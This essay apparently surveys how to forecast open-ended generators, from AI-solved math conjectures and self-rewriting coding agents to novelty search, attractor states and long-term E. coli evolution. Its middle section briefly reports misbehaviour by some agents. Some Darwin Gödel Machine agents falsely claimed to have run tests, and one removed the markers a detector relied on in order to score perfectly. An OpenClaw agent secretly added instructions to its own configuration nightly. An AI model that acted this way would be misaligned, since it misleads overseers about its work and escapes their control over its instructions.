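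| Open problems | Solver | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 68 Erdős conjectures | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 3% |
| OpenAI's roughly 4,000 | Unreleased OpenAI model | about 9%, by groups of results |
| Khaitan and colleagues' 87 | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 10% |
| *OpenProblemBench*'s 82 | GPT-6 Astra | 14%, as evaluators judged it |
| The 49 in *Calabi-Yau at 50* | AI alone, or people using AI | 20% |

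A guess of one in ten for each of these would have been within about a factor of three every time, even though people chose the problems in different ways. It would soon be out of date, because each new model changes the rate.

Published forecasts of the totals are hard to find, and recorded expectations have been both too low and too high. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, had expected a few of the open problems he had mentioned in public to be solved eventually. All the major ones were solved on the night of the October release, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). *Calabi-Yau at 50* is too optimistic. It infers from scores on very hard problems with known answers that AI can solve a typical well-defined research problem 90 percent of the time. But people had already solved all of those problems, so all of them were solvable. On the 49 open problems,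 AI solved five alone and five with human help.

Khaitan and colleagues had a generator, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, forecast its own success. On 12 August it listed 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling, with a probability for each. The researchers later dropped 13, mostly because somebody had already solved them or because the question was faulty. The probabilities for the other 87 added up to about 54 expected solutions, and by 1 September the model had found nine.

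| Model's stated chance | Problems | Share it solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The model's probabilities added up to six times the actual number of solutions, but its ranking was somewhat informative. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71 percent of the time. Four of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or more were solved, compared with five of the other 70. Dividing every probability by six would have corrected the total, but nobody could have known to do that before seeing the results. Some problems were also solved together, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three.

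Human judgements made in advance did less well at predicting which problems would be solved, though the numbers are tiny. Mathematicians had graded the 49 problems by importance. AI, with or without human help, solved 6 of 22 "moderately interesting" problems, 2 of 18 "solid results", 1 of 6 "major advances" and 1 of 3 "breakthroughs". Importance is different from difficulty, which is also hard to judge. Sutherland told Scientific American that experts may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so it keeps that reputation. He expects models to keep finding easy solutions to some of these problems.

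A model's failures on a famous problem are also weak evidence that its successors will fail. After OpenAI announced some of Astra's results, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems "without success . . . (yet)", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude models of the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Others soon confirmed that the proof's Lean code checks, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

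### What passes the verifier

A forecast that a generator will pass the verifier is safer than a forecast that it will solve the intended problem. Khaitan and colleagues received two answers that took advantage of conditions missing from their own wording, and they counted both as failures. One answer set a quantity to zero, so the equation in the question imposed no real condition.

Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set their AI agents to work on open problems, opened on 26 November 2026 and reported 2,616 solutions within days. Lean checks every proof, but Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* explains that some are valid proofs of questions that somebody had translated wrongly into Lean. A Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question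 about fluid flow, and a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, so the mismatch is probably harmless, but a reader who checked only that the code ran would not have noticed it.

### Generators that build on their own results

A single attempt at an open conjecture from scratch is close to an independent trial. Other generators improve their artifacts gradually, so an observer has to forecast the whole series of improvements.

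FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2023, was an early success of this kind with language models. It gave a model some of the best programs so far, the model wrote a new one, and an evaluator ran and scored it. One of its tasks was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

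FunSearch kept its best program, so an observer could predict that its best score would never fall. Mathematicians had already proved that a cap set in six dimensions has at most 112 points, so an observer could be certain that no program would beat that. In eight dimensions, nobody knew whether a cap set of more than 496 points existed, and no amount of knowledge about FunSearch could have settled the question.

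AlphaEvolve offers a better test because it had a track record. At its launch in May 2025, the developers reported that on more than 50 mathematical problems it had matched the best known solution about 75 percent of the time and improved on it about 20 percent of the time. Later that year, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The earlier rates imply about 50 matches and 13 improvements. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several, which is roughly what those rates suggested. The two sets share some problems, so this forecast was easier than one for entirely new problems. The rates also would not have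 helped predict which of the best known results would be improved, and a result that is already optimal cannot be.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the loop to the program that makes the proposals. It starts with a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read and edit files. In each round, it picks agents from an archive, has them rewrite their own code and tests the new versions on programming tasks. The archive lets the search branch off from many earlier agents instead of refining only one (*Darwin Godel Machine*, 2025). The agents cannot change the rules for keeping the archive or choosing which agents to modify.

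*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the best agent's score on part of SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults to repair, rose from 20 to 50 percent. When the researchers removed the archive of earlier versions and always modified the latest one, the score ended only a few points higher than it began. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

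An observer could have forecast the size of the gain quite well from the results of SICA, another coding agent that rewrites itself, which had climbed from 17 to 53 percent on a similar set of tasks. SICA's results would also have given a good forecast for the next system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which reached 56.7 percent on 60 tasks. But a later system with a different language model scored 78.3 percent on those 60 tasks, more than 20 points above any earlier result on record.

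A forecast that a generator will reach its objective can be correct but useless. Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents claimed to have run tests that they had never run. The researchers set the machine to fix this and measured its progress with a detector that looked for markers the software printed whenever an agent used a tool. One agent removed the markers and got a perfect score. A forecast that the score would reach its maximum would have been correct, even though the false claims continued.

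The Huxley-Gödel Machine builds a forecast into its search. Its developers noticed that an agent's score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how they instead rate an agent by the combined results of its *clade*, meaning the agent and all its descendants so far.

In an invented example, agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks, and its three children solve 24, 26 and 28. Agent B solves 26, but its children solve 30, 32 and 34. A search that ranks agents by their own scores would build on A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to build on B, because B's clade (B and its children) has solved 51 percent of its tasks and A's clade has solved 45 percent. This choice relies on a forecast that B's next child will be better, made without predicting what code the child will contain.

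The developers also proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of every clade would be enough to imitate the original Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. In practice the search has to estimate those values from a few noisy tests, and picking the best of many agents biases the winner's score upward. If 80 equally good agents each had a 50 percent chance of solving each of 60 tasks, the best would score about 66 percent by luck, and a forecaster should still expect it to score 50 percent on new tasks. Real agents share a language model and differ less by chance, so the bias is smaller, but the winner's score is still too high on average.

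### When the goal misleads the search

Evolutionary search researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that aiming directly at an ambitious objective can be a poor way to reach it, because the intermediate steps often look nothing like the goal. The first electronic computers needed vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for radio and telephones. A search that scored artifacts by their resemblance to a computer would have discarded the vacuum tube.

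"Abandoning Objectives" (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes an experiment with a simulated robot in a maze where the most direct route toward the exit led to a dead end. A search that favored robots that stopped closer to the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search, which favors robots that stop somewhere new, solved it in 39 of 40. In the first search, a rising score often meant that the robots were settling into the dead end, so an observer who took it for progress would have become more confident as the run got worse.

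Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed several images, and visitors chose the ones they liked to get variations on them. Visitors could also continue from each other's work. Stanley bred a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien's face, and the alien's eyes became the wheels. Brian Woolley and Stanley later took pictures that visitors had bred and made each one the target of an automatic search that used the same kind of image and favored whatever looked most like the target. The search failed to reproduce the more complex pictures, even with many thousands of generations, far more than the visitors had needed.

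POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman and two colleagues introduced in 2019, trains two-legged agents in a simple simulation. It invents obstacle courses, trains an agent on each one, and tries agents from one course on the others. One agent had learned to cross flat ground on one knee. POET moved it to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up, and then moved it back to the flat course, where walking upright worked better than its original gait. When Wang and colleagues trained new agents directly on the hardest courses that POET had invented and solved, the agents failed.

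The choice of targets in these experiments favors the argument. Woolley and Stanley's targets were pictures that visitors had already reached, and POET's hardest courses were ones its own agents had learned to cross. Nobody asked Picbreeder's visitors to breed a particular picture chosen in advance, and they might well have failed too. The forecast that visitors will breed something that looks like a real object covers far more pictures than the forecast that they will breed a particular skull, so the search, which had to reproduce a specific picture, had the harder task.

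Another reply is that the experiments discredit only particular scores. In the maze, measuring distance along the corridors instead of in a straight line would have led the robots to the exit. But that requires knowing the route, and for an ambitious goal the route is usually unknown. Some generators get around this by having a language model judge which artifacts are interesting. The maze also shows that a generator can succeed even with a misleading score. If 3 runs in 40 succeed, *p* = 0.075, and 40 fresh starts would give a 96 percent chance of at least one success.

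The mathematics of 2026 limits the argument further. Settling a conjecture is a fixed and often ambitious objective, yet AI systems have settled many by aiming straight at them. A proof checker doesn't reward an attempt for resembling a proof, so it can't steer a search into a dead end. The models have also learned from a huge mathematical literature, so many of the steps they need already exist. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

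Stanley and Lehman's argument therefore applies best where the intermediate steps do not exist yet and a score has to guide the search through them one at a time. Breeding a complex picture by selecting for resemblance to a target is one such case, and inventing a new field of mathematics may be another. Brown made a related point when he said that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". For an objective like that, neither a record of solved conjectures nor a steadily rising score helps a forecaster much.

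## Forecasting the direction of a generator's output

An observer who cannot predict any single output may still notice that a generator's programs are getting shorter or its pictures darker. A forecast of such a shift is useful only if it is more accurate than the simplest alternative, a forecast of no change.

### Scoring a forecast against no change

Suppose the observer makes a forecast every week. Her skill compares her errors with those of someone who always predicts no change:

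skill = 1 − (sum of her squared errors) ÷ (sum of the squared changes).

The squared changes appear because a forecast of no change is wrong by the amount of the actual change. A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who matches the no-change forecast scores 0, and one who does worse scores below 0.

For example, suppose she predicts that the average length of a generator's latest 100 programs will rise by 10 lines every week. Over four weeks it changes by 12, 6, −2 and 14 lines. Her squared errors add up to 180 and the squared changes to 380, so her skill is 1 − 180/380 = 0.53. If single programs typically differ from the average by 20 lines, chance will move the average by about 3 lines from week to week, so the 2-line fall in the third week could be noise.

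For the coin-toss generator with a fair coin, no forecast does better on average than a forecast of no change. If the coin comes up heads 60 percent of the time, a forecast of a 2,000-point rise over 10,000 steps has a skill above 0.99.

An observer who tracks only the average can also miss artifacts spreading out around it. After 10,000 steps, a hundred copies of the fair-coin generator would still average close to 0, although most of them would be far from it.

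### Which features the observer picks

The same output can look stable by one measure and fast-changing by another. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) followed loops in which one model described a picture and another drew a new picture from the description. The loops started from photographs in six categories. The pictures that started from toilets were the most stable by overall similarity between rounds, but from the tenth round on, fewer than 40 percent of them still contained a toilet. Fire hydrants disappeared in the same way, while people, elephants, trains and apples did not.

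Researchers often use a neural network to compute the features instead of picking them by hand. The network turns each picture or text into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers, so that similar artifacts get similar lists. What counts as similar depends on the network's training.

### Filling a grid

MAP-Elites, the grid-filling algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, builds the chosen features into the search. It starts with some random artifacts and puts each one in the grid cell that matches its features. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, makes a changed copy of the artifact there, and measures the copy's features and score. The copy goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring artifact.

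Mouret, Clune and two colleagues used the method to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. Their features were the share of time each leg spent on the ground, at five levels per leg, giving 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. In simulation, the search filled about 13,000 of them with ways of walking. When the researchers damaged the real robot, it tried gaits from the grid and within about two minutes found one that worked. Someone who had seen one such run could reasonably forecast that another would fill about as many cells, including some with gaits that barely use the left front leg, but could not have described how the joints would move in any of them.

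Coverage gives no information about features outside the grid. A grid of program length and memory use could fill with programs that all run slowly. Forecasting that a grid will fill is also much easier than controlling which cells fill. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark for such control, in which a search must find high-scoring artifacts for a list of wanted cells without finding any for a list of unwanted cells. They suggested that related cells might help steer the search, since a small change is often enough to turn an artifact in one cell into one in a neighbouring cell.

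### Letting a model judge what is interesting

A grid needs features that somebody can list beforehand. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Clune introduced in 2023, uses a language model instead. It trains an agent in a simulated world and favors tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, since those are neither mastered nor hopeless. It also uses the language model to judge which other tasks would be interesting, given what the agent already does well. In a survival game that mixed worthwhile tasks with trivial variations and impossible ones, agents trained on OMNI's choices learned more than agents trained on random tasks or on tasks chosen by success rate alone.

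OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 successor, has no fixed list of tasks. A language model reads an archive of earlier tasks, describes a new one, and writes the code for a simulated world and a check for success. A model then compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interesting enough. An agent trains on the remaining tasks, and its successes and failures go into the archive. Removing the archive or the interest check made the tasks less varied. An observer can forecast that the next task will differ from the archived ones and lie near the edge of the agent's ability, but an enormous number of possible tasks fit that description.

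It is easier to test how far a judge's taste predicts the output when there is something to compare the output with. For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models in place of its human visitors. In each session, a model chose which of 15 pictures to breed from, repeated this for 20 generations, and published one result. The table compares archives of 2,000 pictures, and higher numbers mean a closer match or a wider spread.

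| Who chose the pictures | Match to 1,824 everyday nouns | Visual spread | Spread of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1,000 assigned personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Picbreeder's human visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

Gemini's choices produced pictures almost as recognizable as those from human choices, but hardly more varied than those from random choices. Its archives held dozens of small variations on a few forms, some like foxes and some like fishbones. Earle and colleagues call this "stubborn favoritism". An observer who had seen a few runs could have forecast that Gemini would produce many near-copies of a few forms.

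A forecast made for one judge may not hold for another. Models from the same family produced visibly different styles, Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor, and two smaller Qwen models ended up producing only visual noise. A narrow instruction makes the output much easier to predict. When Earle and colleagues gave one judge a personality that looked for "the dry red color of terracotta clay", it published a large set of nearly identical red swatches.

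### Searching simulated worlds

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* presents ASAL (Automated Search for Artificial Life), a method that uses embeddings to search for the rules of a simulated world. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) searched in three ways, mostly using CLIP, a network that gives a picture and a matching description similar embeddings.

To find a described target, ASAL looks for the rules whose pictures best match a phrase. It can also match a sequence of phrases at different times. Given "one cell" and then "two cells", it found rules under which a cell copies itself. The forecast that the output will look like the description mostly failed where the world could not produce the target. In one world of interacting particles, a caterpillar appeared only when there were at least 1,000 of them, so the forecaster needs to know the world's limits as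 well as the target.

To find continuing novelty, ASAL compares each picture with the earlier picture most similar to it:

repetition = average over times T of the highest similarity between picture T and any earlier picture.

Kumar and colleagues looked for the rules that produce the least repetition on grids of cells that are either alive or dead. A cell's next state depends on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbors are alive. There are nine possible counts for each of two states, so a rule consists of 18 yes-or-no choices, and there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rules. They scored them all, and Conway's Game of Life, famous for its endless variety, came in the top 5 percent. That is encouraging but not very precise, since the top 5 percent contains about 13,000 rules.

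When the researchers measured novelty from raw pixels instead, the search picked a world whose pictures soon stopped changing much by CLIP's measure. The world chosen with CLIP kept changing, even more than the Game of Life. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers used CLIP both to choose that world and to measure it. Still, an observer using pixels and one using CLIP would have made opposite forecasts about whether the pixel-chosen world would keep producing new things.

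ASAL searches for variety by keeping a set of worlds whose images differ as much as possible from one another. With simulated flocking birds, it found the familiar flocks along with groups that snake or circle. The set looked more varied to the researchers when ASAL used CLIP's features than when it used pixel features. Individual worlds were still hard to predict. When Kumar and colleagues blended the rules of two orderly flocks in different proportions, they got disordered motion that resembled neither.

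### Loops that drift to the same places

Some generators move in a recognizable direction that nobody chose. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on conversations between copies of its model Claude Opus 4. According to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), more than 90 percent of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with very few words. Anthropic called this end point the "spiritual bliss" attractor. In a passage that a reader quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic also reported that models reached this state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of automated tests that gave them a task or role.

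Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that a tiny bias builds up when a model keeps responding to its own output. Suppose each message moves the conversation 5 percent of the remaining distance to the end point. The effect of one message is barely noticeable, but 60 messages cover about 95 percent of the distance. If a task pulls the conversation a fifth of the way back to its starting point with each message, the conversation settles only about 20 percent of the way to the end point. That would explain why a task makes the drift rarer, though nobody has shown that this is the mechanism.

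Where a conversation ends up depends on the model. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) let copies of seven models exchange 60 messages with no task, starting from "Hello!". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B settled into spiritual or symbolic talk within the first half. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. A forecast based on Anthropic's report would have been right about four of the seven models and wrong about one of the two that Anthropic made. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, also graded which stage each conversation had reached, but a separate comparison of embeddings also distinguished the two kinds of conversation.

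A 2026 post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, describes a different end point for GPT 5.2, whose copies tend to start designing things. One reader wondered whether such end points reveal what a model prefers. Another replied that small habits could lead there without any preference, just as someone who is already full might keep eating the crisps in front of them.

Ko and Geiping had models debate copies of themselves on 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The conversations' embeddings started close together and then moved toward regions typical of each model. The paper's score for how far apart these regions lie is weak evidence of separation. It divides the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of its nearest neighbor by the spread of the model's own end points. Ko and Geiping read a score above 1 as separation, but the score can never fall below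 1 because the distance between two sets of points includes the spread of both. Two models with the same center and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The repeated runs are better evidence, since selected models returned to similar regions with three different random seeds.

They also paired different models, which makes it possible to properly test a forecast of direction. The baseline forecast is that each model ends where it would have in a debate with itself. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved 67 percent of the way toward its partner's usual end point, and Claude Haiku moved 27 percent. They also moved sideways, by 79 and 73 percent respectively of the distance between the two end points. Even an observer who knew in advance how far each model would move toward its partner's end point would therefore have had a skill of only about 0.4 for GPT-4.1 nano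 and 0.1 for Haiku. These skill figures are rough because they combine averages over topics.

Loops between pictures and captions also drift. Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau (*Patterns*, December 2025) connected a model that draws pictures to one that describes them. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, 100 diverse prompts ended in only 12 themes, including Gothic cathedrals and stormy lighthouses. According to the study's abstract, there were 700 runs of 100 rounds each, at seven settings of randomness. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) reports that neither more varied prompts nor more randomness prevented the drift. An observer could be nearly sure that a new run would end in one of the 12 themes, but if all 12 were equally common and the prompt gave no clue, she would guess the right one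 only one time in 12.

*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) ran a similar loop, partly on photographs of faces. The similarity between one picture and the next generally rose above 0.75 from the second round on. This is evidence that the pictures changed little from round to round, but small changes need not lead to a common end point, as the coin-toss generator shows.

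### Telling steering from collapse

One could object that these loops are predictable only because they have stopped producing anything new. This seems true of the picture loops, since a loop that produces one lighthouse after another soon fails the novelty condition for open-endedness.

A generator can be open-ended even though its direction is easy to forecast. The coin-toss generator with a 60 percent chance of heads is one example. ASAL's search for variety also found forms that nobody had seen before in Lenia, a world of smoothly changing patterns, while it moved in the direction that its measure of difference rewarded.

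To tell whether something is steering a generator's output or the generator is just copying one program, the observer has to look at features that nobody is steering. Suppose the average length of a generator's programs falls from 200 lines to 150. If the programs still take from one to ten seconds to run and solve their tasks in different ways, something is steering the length. If nearly all of them now take two seconds, the generator may be copying one short program.

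Collapse also shows up over time. Kumar and colleagues measured how fast a Lenia world's embedding was changing, and the speed leveled off just when the world looked static. A reader of *models have some pretty funny attractor states* compressed the conversation files, because repetitive text compresses more. The most repetitive file shrank 57-fold, while those of several Claude models shrank 10- to 12-fold. This test is crude because long files also tend to compress better.

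The spread of a generator's output can overstate its meaningful variety. In the rebuilt Picbreeder, the 1,000 personalities produced a wider spread of captions than the human visitors, but unreadable noise patterns made up 10 to 20 percent of the archive. Earle and colleagues suggest captioning the same picture several times. If the captions differ widely, the picture probably adds to the measured variety without showing anything in particular.

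*Mapping LLM attractor states* looks for patterns that persist after a disturbance. This finds where a generator's output ends up, but it doesn't show whether the generator is steered or has collapsed, because a steered generator also returns to its course, as a heated room returns to 20°C. Changing the target is a better test, because a steered generator follows the new target while a collapsed one stays where it was. By this test, Claude's drift into bliss looks like only a partial collapse, since giving the model a task usually prevented it.

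### When the judge changes too

All these forecasts become harder if the judge changes along with the output. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends ASAL in this way. Given the output of a simulated world, a model proposes the next target in words, and the search then changes the world's rules to reach it. Pursuing only the newest target gave more visual novelty. Requiring the world to pass through every earlier target in order gave steadier and more readable histories, and an observer who has read the list of targets knows the course each new world must repeat before adding anything.

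In a hypothetical example, a judge always sets a target 10 units from the generator's latest output, and the output moves halfway there each round. If every target lies in the same direction, the output will be 500 units away after 100 rounds. If the judge tosses a coin each round to choose between two opposite directions, the output will typically be about 50 units away, and no forecast of direction will beat a forecast of no change. The output moves 5 units per round in both cases, so an observer can't tell where it will go from how quickly it follows its targets and has to forecast which targets the judge will set.

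She can find out how much changes in the judge matter by copying the generator, as Ecoffet and colleagues proposed for open-ended search generally, and freezing the judge in half of the copies. If both halves move in the same direction, she can probably ignore the judge's changes over that period. The comparison is less reliable for forecasts further ahead, because the unfrozen judges may have changed more by then.

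A system may also rewrite the instructions that steer it. Sheth and colleagues describe a report of an OpenClaw AI agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behavior only two weeks later. If the agent had also graded itself by that file, its grades could have stayed high throughout. To measure such drift, someone has to ask the agent the same questions every night and score the answers with a judge that the agent cannot edit.

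## Forecasting novelty, progress and total impact

An observer can name some features in advance, such as program length and color. She may also want to know how often a generator will make something she has never seen, how fast its results will improve, and how large the total impact of all its artifacts will be.

### How much of the output will be new

Suppose she has seen 1,000 programs and sorted them into kinds by the method each one uses. Some kinds have turned up dozens of times, and 300 have turned up only once. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next program will be of a kind she hasn't seen:

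chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once ÷ items seen = 300 ÷ 1,000 = 0.30.

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the estimate at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, while working on the Enigma cipher. It assumes that the order of arrival makes no difference, so any of the 1,000 programs was equally likely to arrive last. The last program would have been new on arrival only if no other program was of the same kind, which is true of 300 of them. The next program should therefore be new about 30% of the time. With 1,000 items, the typical error is at most about three percentage points.

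The observer doesn't need to know anything about the unseen kinds, not even how many there are, but she must assume that every program is drawn independently from the same mixture. That assumption fails if the generator has just received a better language model or if it builds on its own earlier programs.

The estimate also depends on how she groups the programs. If she counts two programs as the same kind only when their text is identical, nearly all will be unique and the estimate will be close to 1. If her kinds are as broad as "sorts a list" and "searches a list", it will be close to 0. Both forecasts can be accurate, so she has to decide which kinds matter before she counts.

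To look beyond the next item, she can use the whole record of counts. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, wondered how many new species another two years would bring. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. The statistician Ronald Fisher estimated the answer by alternately adding and subtracting these counts, 118 − 74 + 44 − …, which comes to about 75 species. This method works for a second sample up to the size of the first, but for larger samples the estimate soon starts to swing wildly.

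A longer forecast needs a rule for how quickly new kinds become rarer, such as Heaps' law, which was first noticed in the vocabulary of texts. Under this law, the number of distinct kinds after *n* items is roughly proportional to *n*^β, where β is a number below 1 that the observer fits to past data. If β = 0.7, each doubling of the items multiplies the number of kinds by 2^0.7, or about 1.62.

Heaps' law and the Good–Turing estimate agree when items are independent draws and the frequencies of the kinds fall off as a power law, because the share of observed kinds that have been seen only once then approaches β. With β = 0.7 and 300 kinds seen once, the observer should have seen about 429 kinds in all. The table continues her forecast.

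| Programs seen | Kinds seen | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 429 | 0.30 |
| 2,000 | 696 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 2,148 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10,765 | 0.075 |

If she had applied the 30 percent chance to all of the next 99,000 programs, she would have expected 29,700 new kinds, almost three times too many. Her forecast is also sensitive to β. If the true value were 0.6, a hundredfold increase in programs would multiply the number of kinds by 16 instead of 25.

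### Does one new thing lead to another?

Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, found Heaps' law in four records of human activity: the words in texts, the songs people played on an online music service, the Wikipedia pages they edited, and the tags they attached to things such as photographs and bookmarks. β differed between the records but was always below 1. In most of the records, "new" meant new to one person, such as a song she hadn't played before, so the evidence is more about how people explore than how they invent.

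To explain the pattern, Tria and colleagues used an urn of colored balls. Someone draws a ball, notes its color, and puts it back with ρ extra balls of the same color, which makes familiar colors more likely. If nobody has drawn that color before, they also add ν + 1 balls in brand-new colors. The number of colors drawn then grows as *n*^(ν/ρ) when ν is smaller than ρ, and in proportion to *n* when ν is larger. With ρ = 10 and ν = 7, for example, β is 0.7. In this model, every novelty expands what the biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the "adjacent possible", the things one step away from what already exists.

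*Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion* (2018) reports that an urn holding all its colors from the start cannot reproduce the observed patterns, however many colors it holds. But independent draws from a fixed, infinite list also produce Heaps' law if the frequencies have the right distribution, so Heaps' law alone doesn't show that possibilities expand.

There is better evidence that novelties come in bunches. Tria and colleagues grouped songs by their writers, and Wikipedia pages by the page that first linked to them. Events from the same group followed one another much more closely in the real records than in shuffled ones. A single discovery may set off a burst, so an observer of a generator like this should trust her forecast of the number of new kinds more over a long stretch than over the next few items.

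### Progress in a flask

New kinds are not always better, so an observer interested in progress needs a way to measure it. The longest careful record of such measurements comes from bacteria. Since 1988 Richard Lenski and his colleagues have kept 12 populations of *E. coli* growing in the same sugary medium. Every day they move a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, which allows about 6.6 generations of growth, and every 75 days they freeze a sample. They can then thaw old samples and make different generations compete in the same flask. They measure fitness as the ratio of the competitors' growth rates.

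In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. With *t* as the number of generations and *w* as average fitness relative to the ancestor, the curves were

hyperbolic: w = 1 + 0.7007 × *t* ÷ (*t* + 4431)

power law: w = (1 + 0.00515 × *t*)^0.095

Both curves flatten over time, but the hyperbolic curve cannot rise above 1.70, while the power law has no upper limit. When the researchers fitted the curves to only the early generations, the power law predicted the later generations accurately, and the hyperbolic curve's predictions were always too low.

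In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) then tested the curves on 10,000 generations that evolved after they had fitted the curves. They ran more than 1,100 new competitions with bacteria from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000.

| | Gain in fitness, generations 40,000 to 60,000 |
|---|---|
| Hyperbolic forecast | 1.3% |
| Power-law forecast | 3.9% |
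| Observed average | 5.1% |

The power law has a skill score of 0.94 and the hyperbolic curve 0.45, measured against a forecast of no change. Even the power law's forecast was a little too low, by slightly more than chance would easily explain. The forecast was for the average gain, and individual populations gained from 2.5 to 7.6 percent.

The curve is smooth only over long periods. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, fitness rose in steps for about the first 2,000 generations because each early beneficial mutation had a large effect. An observer watching one flask at that time would have seen sudden jumps whose timing the curve could not predict.

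Lenski and colleagues also left three of the twelve populations out of the test because the standard competition no longer worked on them. One of the three had evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the medium that neither the ancestor nor any other population could use. This was the most surprising invention in the experiment, and nothing in the fitness curve indicated that it was coming.

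Forecasters can extrapolate the curve without knowing why the gains shrink. This may be fortunate, since *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing curve gives little evidence for one explanation over another. But without an explanation, forecasters can't tell when the extrapolation will fail.

Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, recalculated the bacteria's fitness from the same competitions, measuring the advantage per daily growth cycle instead of per generation. The long-term trend was the same, but the ranking of the 12 populations, including which one was fittest, changed at almost every point in time. So a forecast that "the bacteria will keep getting fitter, but more slowly" holds under both measures, while a forecast of which population will lead depends on the measure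 used.

### The same gain from different mutations

An experiment with yeast shows more directly that different steps can lead to the same result. In *Global Epistasis Makes Adaptation Predictable Despite Sequence-Level Stochasticity*, Kryazhimskiy, Rice and colleagues (2014) let 432 copies of a single yeast cell line evolve separately for 250 generations. They picked 64 of the evolved lines, some fitter than others, as founders. Each founder started ten new populations, and all 640 evolved for another 500 generations.

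The populations gained an average of 6.6 percent in fitness, but some gained much more than others. Kryazhimskiy and colleagues worked out where the differences came from.

| Source of differences in the gain | Share |
|---|---|
| How fit the founder was | 46% |
| Which mutations the founder carried | 4% |
| Chance during evolution | 29% |
| Measurement error | 21% |

Less fit founders had descendants that gained more fitness, so an observer who knew only a founder's fitness could predict those gains almost as well as one who knew its whole genome. A forecast for a single population would still be mediocre, because half the variation is chance or measurement error. If the observer forecast the average of a founder's ten populations, the variation from those two sources would shrink to a tenth, and the founder's fitness would account for about 84 percent of the remaining variation.

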